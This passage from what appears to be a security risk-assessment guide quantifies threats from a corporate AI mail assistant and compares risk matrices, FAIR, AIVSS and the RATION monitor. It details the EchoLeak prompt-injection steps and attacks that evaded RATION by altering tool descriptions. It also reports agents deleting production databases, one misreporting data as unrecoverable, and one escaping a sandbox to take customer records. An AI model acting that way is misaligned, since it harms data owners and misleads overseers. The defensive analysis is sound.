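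The theft requires data worth stealing, a way for the attacker to give the agent instructions, and a way for the data to get out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails however the attacker words the email. A filter, by contrast, has to recognize each new wording. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has about an even chance of getting one through in 14 independent tries, and a 95% chance in 60.

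For the mail assistant, a filter on outgoing mail that missed 5% of stolen data instead of 25% would cut the estimate from 0.2 leaks a year to 0.04, at least until attackers learned what it missed. If the assistant couldn't send anything to outside addresses, the estimate for leaks by email would be zero, and the team would no longer need to know how many hostile emails arrive or how often the model follows their instructions, which are the hardest numbers to estimate.

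However, the company bought the assistant partly to answer customers, so blocking outgoing mail would remove much of its value. Allowing it to reply only to people who wrote first wouldn't stop data from reaching the attacker, who is one of those people. The company could instead have employees check and send the assistant's drafts, or let the assistant open only the record of the customer it is answering. The second option would mainly lower the estimate of impact, because an attacker might still trick the assistant but would get one record instead of the whole list.

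Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found such flaws, and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such a fix doesn't always keep data from getting out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker hide stolen data in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but by January 2025 researchers had found a way to get data out of the same product without a click.

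The test covers only theft by outsiders. An agent that never reads text from outsiders can still delete records by mistake, and an employee misusing an assistant can read its answers on the screen.

### Attackers who direct the agent

The no-click attack on Copilot is called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the security company Aim Security made it work:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request, which gets it past Microsoft's injection detector.
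2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows its instructions.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen text.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

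Aim Security privately reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, but there are no known customer losses.

Copilot's permissions also limited what an attacker could have taken, because Copilot could read only what that one employee could open. A similar attack on the mail assistant could reach 2,000 mailboxes. A team that uses EchoLeak as a scenario should therefore base its damage estimate on what its own assistant can access.

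Confirmed thefts by injection are scarce in public reports. The security company Intrinsec collected 36 cases involving companies' language models, 20 of them real incidents and 16 research. Its *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* counts five cases of indirect injection, two of them real. In one of the two, businesses hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants favor their products. This could mislead customers, but it didn't involve theft.

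*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop. The case is evidence that a large business was willing to ask agents for such data, but not that agents gave up anything valuable.

Survey evidence suggests that weak access controls and attacks on AI systems go together. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. However, only 40% of all the organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, 60% of the whole sample lacked these controls, and the gap is 32 percentage points, which is large but smaller than the 92% figure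 alone suggests.

### Employees who reach over-shared data

An employee may not need to trick the assistant to get restricted data. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points out that an agent with company-wide credentials can fetch material that the person asking couldn't open directly. For example, the mail assistant's service account has permission to read a manager's correspondence, so if an employee asks for it, only the model's judgment can prevent the assistant from handing it over. Someone who steals the employee's password would have the same access.

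Loose permissions cause trouble even when an assistant respects them. A salary spreadsheet may have been open to the whole company for years without anyone finding it, but an assistant with good search can find it in seconds. This makes misuse much more likely, even though the same people have access to the file as before.

The evidence on frequency is poor. Intrinsec found four cases of assistants with excessive permissions, two of them real, and its category includes outsiders who had taken over an employee's account. Misuse is also hard to detect in a log because a dishonest request can look like ordinary work. The mail assistant's team could compare what the assistant opened for each employee with what that employee may open without it, and review any mismatches. But in the first design the log records only the service account, so the team would first have to record who made each request.

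For the worked example, the team assumes 0.08 serious cases a year, or one every 12 or 13 years, at an average cost of $1.25 million. A typical case would be a salesperson who takes the customer list to a competitor. With 2,000 staff, that is only one serious case a year per 25,000 employees, but it is high compared with the overall rate of security incidents. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) estimates from reported incidents that a typical company has a 9.3% chance of any significant incident in a year, whereas the team's figure covers one kind of incident through one system.

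The loss estimate also looks high. Cyentia Institute groups insider misuse with accidental disclosure and finds a median loss of only $6,900 in 2024, although one case in ten cost more than $1.6 million. An average of $1.25 million makes sense only if the team counts only serious thefts and excludes snooping by employees. However, Cyentia Institute's figures mostly cover direct costs, and the main cost of a stolen customer list may be the loss of those customers. The team could keep both numbers for now, provided it writes down this narrow definition and doesn't later add snooping to the count.

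### Agents that exceed their task by mistake

Agents have already caused losses without an attacker or a dishonest employee. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it on its own. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud host.

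The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway's setup didn't require confirmation and that the backups were stored close enough to the main database to be deleted with it. Rental businesses temporarily lost their bookings and customer records. Railway, which also keeps separate disaster backups, restored the data. Euronews (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder confirmed the recovery two days after the incident.

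The lasting loss was therefore mostly downtime and staff time. Yet the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Teams that take loss estimates from such databases should check what happened after the first reports.

A similar incident in July 2025 involved the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. The software investor Jason Lemkin said that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes and then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. In both cases, the safeguard was a copy of the data that survived the agent's mistake. The Replit case also shows why a team should verify the damage independently instead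 of relying on the agent's report.

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked for help on an internal forum and followed an AI agent's bad advice. The Guardian (2026) reports that this exposed a large amount of sensitive user and company data to Meta's engineers for two hours. Meta confirmed the leak but said that "No user data was mishandled". *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the leak triggered a Sev-1 alert inside the company. Narrower permissions for the agent might not have helped, because the employee made the change that exposed the data.

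In October 2026, a mistake of this kind reached a different company when an AI agent took customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login and security software to developers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the access to a security researcher's agent that had escaped its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) adds that the first confirmed access came on October 25. WorkOS noticed an unusual volume of queries on October 30 and removed public access to the tool. The records left the company regardless of what the researcher intended. The five-day gap suggests that an alarm based on volume may miss an agent that takes data slowly.

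Like OWASP's incident records, these cases don't provide a rate. Tests can provide one, but usually for something much milder than a loss. Goel gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that needed only simple file tools and found that it used the command line in four of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be 15% or 70%. Using a more powerful tool than necessary also only makes an accident more likely; it isn't one itself.

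The mail assistant's team assumes that costly mistakes, such as sending a contract to the wrong person or entering the wrong bank details in a customer's record, happen 1.5 times a year and cost $40,000 on average. With 5 million requests a year, that is one in about 3.3 million requests. The assistant would make far more errors than this, but most would be caught by employees or cause no harm. Unlike the estimate for a major leak, this one is easy to test, because if it is right, only about 22% of years would pass without a costly mistake.

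### When several agents share the work

The company might later split the mail assistant into several agents, perhaps one to read mail, one to look up customers and one to write replies. That could make mistakes harder to catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers chose data that made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the programs written by a team of agents had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those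 written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

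Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder focused on its own part, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice harm or fix the harm they noticed. Across models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, and it relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts.

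Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. For a team of mail agents, one agent could be responsible for everything that leaves the company. The security team shouldn't count a review by another agent as a control until it has tested it.

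The study tested only Claude models on tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and business goals. It did not measure leaks or accidents, so it gives no figure to multiply by the 1.5 mistakes a year.

### What a leak costs

The most common cost of a leak isn't always the one that makes it expensive. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examines US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, about 38,000 of which had recorded losses. It divides those losses into response and recovery, business interruption, liability to others, and money lost to the attacker. Response and recovery costs appeared in almost 70% of claims but made up about 29% of known losses. Business interruption appeared in about 10% of claims but made up 22% of losses. Liability appeared in only 6.4% of claims, with a median of about $22,000, but extreme cases exceeded $4.1 million.

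Verizon's data excludes reputational damage, so it largely omits the cost of losing customers after a breach. IBM includes lost business, which, together with detection and escalation, made up 63% of the breach costs in its study.

The mail assistant's team can use these components to check whether its totals are plausible. The table shows two invented leaks, one with a loss near the median of the team's estimate and one with a loss near the 95th percentile, which only one leak in 20 would exceed.

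| Component | $300,000 leak | $3 million leak |
|---|---|---|
| Response: investigation, notices to customers | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Downtime: staff work without the assistant | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal: claims and regulators | $40,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Customers who leave | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |

The larger leak costs ten times as much in total, but its response costs are only about three times as high. Lawsuits and lost customers account for most of the difference. A security team knows response costs best, so it might badly underestimate the cost of a large leak if it doesn't ask the legal and sales departments.

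### What published loss figures leave out

Published figures for the cost of a breach vary widely. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) covers claims at the insurer Coalition, while Claims Journal (2026) covers large accounts at another insurer, Chubb.

| Source | Loss per event | Main reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
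| Verizon | Median $83,000; $283,000 for companies with revenue above $250 million | Counts only insured losses; omits claims with no payout |
| Cyentia Institute | Median $603,000; average $14 million | Relies on reported losses, mostly direct costs |
| IBM | Average $4.99 million; $5.89 million for prompt injection | IBM sells security products; few cases involve prompt injection |
| Risk & Insurance | Average $116,000 | Covers one insurer's customers |
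| Claims Journal | Average about $4.4 million | Covers only companies with revenue of $1 billion or more |

IBM's average is 60 times Verizon's median. Much of that gap arises because a few huge losses pull an average up but barely move a median. Verizon says its own average would be at least seven figures, but doesn't publish it so that people won't repeat it out of context.

Verizon's median excludes the claims with no recorded payout, about 45% of those in its data, often because the loss was smaller than the deductible. Including them would lower the median. However, the recorded losses are too small because they leave out uninsured costs and amounts above coverage caps. The figures for recent breaches may also still rise, since lawsuits can take years.

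Losses also vary with company size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 24% of claims from companies with revenue of $2 billion or more reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller companies. The trend in claim size also depends on an insurer's customers. In 2025, the average claim roughly doubled among Chubb's large accounts and fell by 19% at Coalition.

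IBM's figure for prompt injection seems the most relevant to the mail assistant, but it may be the least reliable. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organizations, and only about one in five, or around 120, reported an attack on AI models or applications. Prompt injection was only one type of these attacks, so one or two very large losses could have moved the average by a million dollars.

### The mail assistant's loss figures

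The team models the loss from an injected leak with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This distribution is often used for losses that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. It needs only two parameters, the median loss M and sigma (σ), which sets how widely the losses spread.

```
average         = M × e^(σ²/2)    = $300,000 × 2.66 = about $800,000
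95th percentile = M × e^(1.645σ)  = $300,000 × 10.0 = about $3 million
```

Here M is $300,000 and σ is 1.4. About three quarters of leaks would cost less than the $800,000 average, and the worst 5% would account for about 40% of total losses. At 0.2 leaks a year, the company would expect 20 leaks in a century, about one of which would cost more than $3 million. It therefore can't check its estimate of large losses against its own experience and needs data from other companies.

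Those data suggest that σ could be higher. In Verizon's claims, the largest 10% exceed 11 times the median and the largest 2.5% exceed 60 times the median, which implies a σ of about 2. Cyentia Institute's figures for companies with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion imply a similar σ. With a σ of 2 and the same median, the mail assistant's average loss would rise from $800,000 to $2.2 million, and the 95th percentile from $3 million to about $8 million.

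The team has fair reasons to keep σ at 1.4. The published data combine many companies and kinds of incident, so the losses vary more than they would for one threat to one company. The estimate also puts 2.2% of leaks above $5 million, close to Verizon's 2.5% and well above NetDiligence's 0.7% for companies with revenue under $2 billion. The team should still show managers the result with a σ of 2, because that value nearly triples the average loss and the evidence doesn't rule it out.

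Narrower permissions would reduce the largest losses most. If the assistant could open only one customer's record at a time, small leaks would cost about as much as before, but a single email could no longer expose the whole list. The team would then need to lower σ as well as re-estimate the median.

| Threat | Events a year | Average loss per event | Least certain part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration by injected email | 0.2 | $800,000 | Frequency, and the size of the largest losses |
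| Employee misuse | 0.08 | $1,250,000 | Frequency, because misuse looks like normal work |
| Mistaken action | 1.5 | $40,000 | The rare expensive mistake |

Deliberate misaligned action has no row in the table yet because its likelihood depends on a different kind of evidence. The costs behind the averages for employee misuse and mistaken action also vary widely. If one mistake in 100 cost $2 million, such mistakes would account for $20,000 of the $40,000 average, and the company would probably run the assistant for decades without seeing one.

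## How estimates become a ranking: risk matrices, severity scores and loss models

The mail assistant's team now has a frequency and an average loss for three threats and needs to decide which to deal with first. Security teams usually rank threats with a risk matrix, an estimate of yearly loss or a severity score. For the mail assistant, these methods rank the three threats differently.

### The five-by-five matrix

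A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes its popularity partly to its simplicity, its traffic-light colors and the belief that it suits projects with little data. The company's matrix has five bands on each side:

| Band | Events a year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | Under $10,000 |
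| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 1 | Over $10 million |

A threat's score is its frequency band multiplied by its loss band. Expected annual loss multiplies the estimates themselves.

| Threat | Events a year | Average loss | Matrix score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | 1.5 (band 5) | $40,000 (band 2) | 10 | $60,000 |
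| Exfiltration by injected email | 0.2 (band 3) | $800,000 (band 3) | 9 | $160,000 |
| Employee misuse | 0.08 (band 2) | $1,250,000 (band 4) | 8 | $100,000 |

The matrix ranks mistaken action first of the three threats, although it has the lowest expected loss. The matrix puts only one of the three pairs of threats in the right order, while random guessing would get 1.5 right on average.

The error comes from multiplying band numbers as if they were amounts. Mistakes happen 7.5 times as often as injected leaks, which moves them up two bands and raises their score by two thirds. An injected leak costs 20 times as much as a mistake, but that moves it up only one band and raises its score by half.

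The result also depends on where the band limits are set. If the frequency limits were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so that each middle band's upper limit was ten times its lower limit on both axes, exfiltration would score 9 and the other two threats 8. With tenfold bands, adding the band numbers would make more sense than multiplying them, because the numbers are rough logarithms and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying amounts. All three threats would then score 6, which is fair because their expected losses are within a factor of three of one another. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, and many practitioners simply use the ones in their company's guidelines.

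### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can have the same rating. In the company's matrix, the cell that contains exfiltration covers expected losses from $10,000 a year (0.1 × $100,000) to $500,000 a year (0.5 × $1 million).

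Better bands can't remove the problem entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points of equal risk on a graph form a downward-sloping curve. For example, a loss of $100,000 a year could be one event that costs $100,000 or ten that cost $10,000 each. But the borders of a matrix cell are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow that curve. Some threats in a higher-rated cell will therefore pose less risk than some in a lower-rated one.

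Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that every threat's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, and that a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A threat with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it a low risk. The product of the two values is 0.14. A threat with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, but its product is 0.09. In this example, every medium threat has a smaller product than every low one.

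The mail assistant's threats follow this pattern, since the more often one happens, the less it costs each time. Many other threats do too, because organizations work hardest to prevent the events that would hurt them most.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. The researchers had to add made-up data points to produce the kind of error that Cox described. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. One set of infections can't show how often matrices fail elsewhere, but it suggests that matrices can sort risks that differ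 by several orders of magnitude.

Cox also set three conditions for coloring a matrix consistently: every red cell must represent more risk than every green one, no small change may move a threat straight from green to red, and equal risks must get the same color as far as possible. These conditions force the whole bottom row and left column to be green and rule out red in the next row and column. A very rare catastrophe therefore can't be red. Many managers would object, perhaps with good reason, but a company that colors such a cell red is no longer ranking threats by expected loss.

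### FAIR and the loss curve

Expected annual loss gives the team a ranking it can defend, but the $160,000 figure for exfiltration is an average over many years. Exfiltration would cost nothing in about four years out of five and more than $160,000 in most of the others.

FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a widely used method for describing this spread. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and breaks both parts down further. The figures below are for exfiltration.

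```
loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
     0.2 a year      =       40 a year        ×     0.005

loss magnitude       = primary loss + secondary loss
```

Threat event frequency is how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss, here by sending a hostile email that reaches the model. Susceptibility is the chance that such an act succeeds. Primary losses follow directly from the event, while secondary losses come from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. In the earlier example of a $3 million leak, lawsuits and lost customers accounted for $2.2 million. FAIR also covers accidents, so the team can use it for mistaken actions.

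FAIR can break susceptibility down into the attacker's capability and the strength of the defense, both expressed as percentiles. In this breakdown, an attacker whose capability is above the defense's range always succeeds. This describes a language model poorly, because the model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. The FAIR Institute lets analysts stop at whichever level suits their data, so the team can estimate susceptibility directly from its test results.

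Analysts then usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to show the range of possible results. For exfiltration, it would work like this:

1. Draw the number of leaks in one imaginary year, using an average of 0.2. The answer is usually zero.
2. For each leak, draw a loss from the team's lognormal distribution, with a median of $300,000 and a σ of 1.4.
3. Add up the losses for the year.
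4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count the share of years in which the total exceeds each amount.

The result is a loss curve, which gives the chance of losing more than a given amount in a year. The table shows approximate points on each threat's curve. The team hasn't estimated how widely the costs of misuse and mistakes vary, so the table uses the same σ of 1.4 for all three threats.

| Chance that a year's losses exceed | Exfiltration | Employee misuse | Mistaken action |
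|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| $1 million | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $3 million | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

The ranking depends on the size of loss the company is concerned about. Mistakes are slightly more likely than exfiltration to cost over $100,000 in a year, but exfiltration is about 20 times as likely to cost over $1 million. Exfiltration and employee misuse are about equally likely to cost over $10 million.

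### When the tail should outweigh the mean

Expected loss is a good guide when a company can easily absorb each loss and faces enough similar losses for them to average out. Mistaken actions that cost $40,000 each fit this description. The company can budget $60,000 a year for them and won't be far wrong over a decade.

Rare, very large losses (the tail) should take priority when one event could put the company out of business or do harm that money can't repair. Suppose the company's cash and insurance would cover $3 million of losses in a year. Employee misuse has less than twice the expected loss of mistaken action, but it is dozens of times more likely to cost over $3 million, so the company has good reason to spend far more on preventing it.

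Estimates of the tail are also the weakest. With a σ of 2 instead of 1.4, the chance that exfiltration costs over $10 million in a year rises from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the published claims data can't rule out the higher figure. The company should favor controls that cap the loss, such as a limit on how many customer records one request can open, because they help whichever σ is right.

### What CVSS measures

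A security team may already rank its software flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to take part. It also depends on the possible damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and others connected to it.

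The base score is the same for every company that has the flaw. A software supplier can therefore use it to describe a problem to thousands of customers at once, but it can't reflect how often attackers target a particular company or what that company's data is worth. In *Why Vulnerability Management Must Move Beyond CVSS*, Ahmed (2026) argues that teams should also consider exploitability, the asset's context and possible attack paths.

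CVSS-style scoring is nevertheless spreading to AI. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer forbids. The scale rates how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use.

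### Scoring the mail assistant with AIVSS

OWASP's AIVSS adapts CVSS to agents. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to ten features that could make a flaw more dangerous. This description covers version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The team first needs a base score for the injected email. An outsider can send it without an account, but the attack is difficult to carry out, and an employee has to ask the assistant to read the email. A successful attack would expose customer records and could alter them, but it wouldn't take the system down. An OWASP example about impersonation uses the same settings and has a base score of 7.4.

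The team then rates each feature 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial or limited, and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It sends mail and edits records without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can make changes, but only through email and customer records |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Ordinary text directs its actions |
| Context | 1.0 | It acts on mail, documents and records |
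| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same input can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its log is incomplete |
| Persistence | 0.5 | The team assumes that it remembers only the current session |
| Dynamic identity | 0 | It has one fixed service account |
| Multiple agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own instructions or tools |

The ratings add up to 5.5, and the team can now calculate the score:

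```
uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ratings / 10) × threat multiplier
       = (10 − 7.4) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.39

AIVSS  = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor
       = (7.4 + 1.39) × 1.0 = 8.8
```

The first bracket is the distance between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the ratings determine how much of it to add. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the exploit, 0.97 if only a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A score of 8.8 is "High", just below "Critical", which starts at 9.0.

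### Problems with the AIVSS score

OWASP warns teams not to average the scores of different findings, because "averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation." Ordinal values show the order of levels but not the distance between them. However, the AIVSS formula averages ten ordinal ratings.

This can change the ranking. Suppose one agent scores "partial" on all ten factors and another scores "full" on four and "none" on six. Their totals are 5 and 4, so the first agent gets the larger uplift. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the totals would be 3 and 4 and the order would reverse. The average also gives the ability to act without approval the same weight as a natural language interface.

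The mail assistant gets the safest AIVSS rating for identity because it uses a fixed service account. But that account is the assistant's most dangerous feature, since it can open all 2,000 mailboxes. If the company rebuilt the assistant to use the permissions of whichever employee was asking, the identity rating would rise to at least 0.5 and the AIVSS score would rise from 8.8 to 8.9. The safer design would score worse unless the assessor also lowered the base score or the mitigation factor.

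The uplift also narrows the range of scores. In OWASP's ten worked examples, base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and three are Critical, while AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0 and seven are Critical. OWASP advises teams to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a team would have no basis for choosing among those seven.

The bigger danger is mistaking severity for likelihood. The mail assistant would score 8.8 whether it received four hostile emails a year or 4,000. Like MITRE's maturity grades, the threat multiplier reflects whether an exploit exists or is in use, but not how often a company will face it. The score also gives little weight to controls. A better outgoing-mail filter could cut expected leaks by 80%, but even the strongest controls can lower an AIVSS score by only a third.

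Yet OWASP tells teams to use the AIVSS ranking as the main input for deciding what to fix, and suggests entering the scores directly in a risk register. That would be misleading for the mail assistant's three threats. OWASP's closest example to employee misuse is an ordinary user exploiting an agent's administrator access, which has a base score of 8.7. The mail assistant's ratings raise that to 9.4, so misuse would rank above exfiltration. A narrower view of the damage would lower the misuse score and might put exfiltration above it. Mistaken action would be hard to score, because an assistant that sends a contract to the wrong person may have no flaw that could be described in CVSS.

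The ten factors are still a useful checklist for reviewing a design. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method to accompany the scores. In a draft by CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, assessors choose among levels defined in words. The top impact level is a threat to the whole organization's viability, to public safety or to critical infrastructure. Assessors then look up the combination of levels in a table, which avoids arithmetic on ordinal ratings but doesn't provide a frequency.

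### Using measured risk to limit an agent

RATION, a monitor that Du and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to measure the risk of each action as an agent works, keep a running total and intervene when the total passes a limit.

Before a task begins, RATION uses a language model to extract explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. It also uses records of similar past tasks to determine which tools the agent may use and how many tool calls, changes and tokens (units of text) are normal. By default, the threshold for each of these three amounts is the 95th percentile of past use. If the agent breaks an explicit limit or tries a forbidden tool, RATION blocks the action. If the agent exceeds a threshold, RATION prompts it to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half.

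On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION more than halved the attack success rate, to 16.5%, without making the agent less useful. Under attack, the agent completed 69.1% of its tasks with RATION and 65.7% without it. When there was no attack, it completed about 80% in both cases. A stricter defense that removed tools cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

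Ordinary rules produced most of the reduction in successful attacks. On another benchmark, the explicit limits alone reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds for normal use reduced it to 1.4%, but lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In a set of telecom tasks, those thresholds prevented no further attacks.

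Du and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get past RATION. In the telecom tasks, the best of these succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. Most worked by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each task, the best attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time.

For the mail assistant, a limit on recipients wouldn't stop an attacker who had written the complaint that the employee wanted answered. The thresholds might not help either, because they measure activity instead of money or harm. An email containing the whole customer list counts as one change, the same as an ordinary reply. The team could add its own measure, such as the number of customer records opened per request, which would be much closer to the loss it wants to prevent.

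### Whether rough numbers are worse than honest categories

Many of the numbers behind a loss curve are educated guesses, and critics cited in *Modelling cyber risk* say that FAIR's results are still guesswork. A simulation can make this worse by turning a few guesses into a smooth curve that managers may trust too much. On this view, a team that knows only that a threat is "medium" should say so. In a related criticism of matrices, Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, argues that people who debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would do better to map out possible accidents and check that the critical controls work.

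Categories can also be misleading. The security team at Swisscom, a telecom company, found that its heat map, a colored risk matrix, was biased and didn't make clear what "red" or "high" meant, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*. Two managers can agree that a threat's likelihood is "high" when one means once a year and the other means once in 20 years. They would notice the disagreement if they wrote down numbers.

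Giving a range is a better way to deal with false precision. The Open Group, which publishes a standard for FAIR analysis, recommends ranges wide enough to contain the true value and warns that very narrow ones can mislead decision-makers. A range can also be too wide. The Open Group's example is an estimate that a Boeing 787's wingspan is between 1 and 1,000 feet, which is true but doesn't help someone building a hangar. Under the standard, an estimate is precise enough when more precision wouldn't change the decision.

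For exfiltration, the team's 90% range was about 0.02 to 2 leaks a year. At an average loss of $800,000, that is $16,000 to $1.6 million a year, and the expected losses from the other two threats both fall within that range. If the team knew those two expected losses exactly, and the plausible leak rates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centered on 0.2, exfiltration would have only about a 63% chance of costing more than employee misuse in the long run and about a 76% chance of costing more than mistaken action.

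A simulation that drew the leak rate from this range would also give a higher average loss from exfiltration, about $430,000 a year instead of $160,000. The high rates in the range add more to the average than the low rates take away. The team should show managers both figures and explain that the lower one comes from taking 0.2 as the true rate.

The team should therefore rank exfiltration first, but with little confidence that it belongs above employee misuse. The matrix score of 9 does not show this uncertainty. Exfiltration would score 6 at the low end of the range and 15 at the high end.

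The team may not need to rank the two threats before it acts, because a control that reduces both is worth considering whichever is larger. If the assistant could open only what the employee using it is allowed to open, a dishonest employee would gain less from it, and an injected email could reach fewer mailboxes.

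## Revising estimates after deployment

Once the mail assistant is running, the team can check its estimates against events. If the first year passes without a known leak, the team should lower its estimate of 0.2 leaks a year, but not by much. How much depends on how likely the team was to notice a leak.

### What a quiet year is worth

Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate, called the prior, with new evidence. A Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for the average number of events per year, such as leaks, because updating it requires only addition. Its mean is its shape parameter divided by its rate parameter. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 5, the mean is 0.2 leaks a year, and the prior counts about as much as a record of one leak in five years.

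Each detected leak adds 1 to the shape parameter. Each year of observation adds 1 to the rate parameter if the team would notice every leak, but only 0.3 if it would notice 30% of them.

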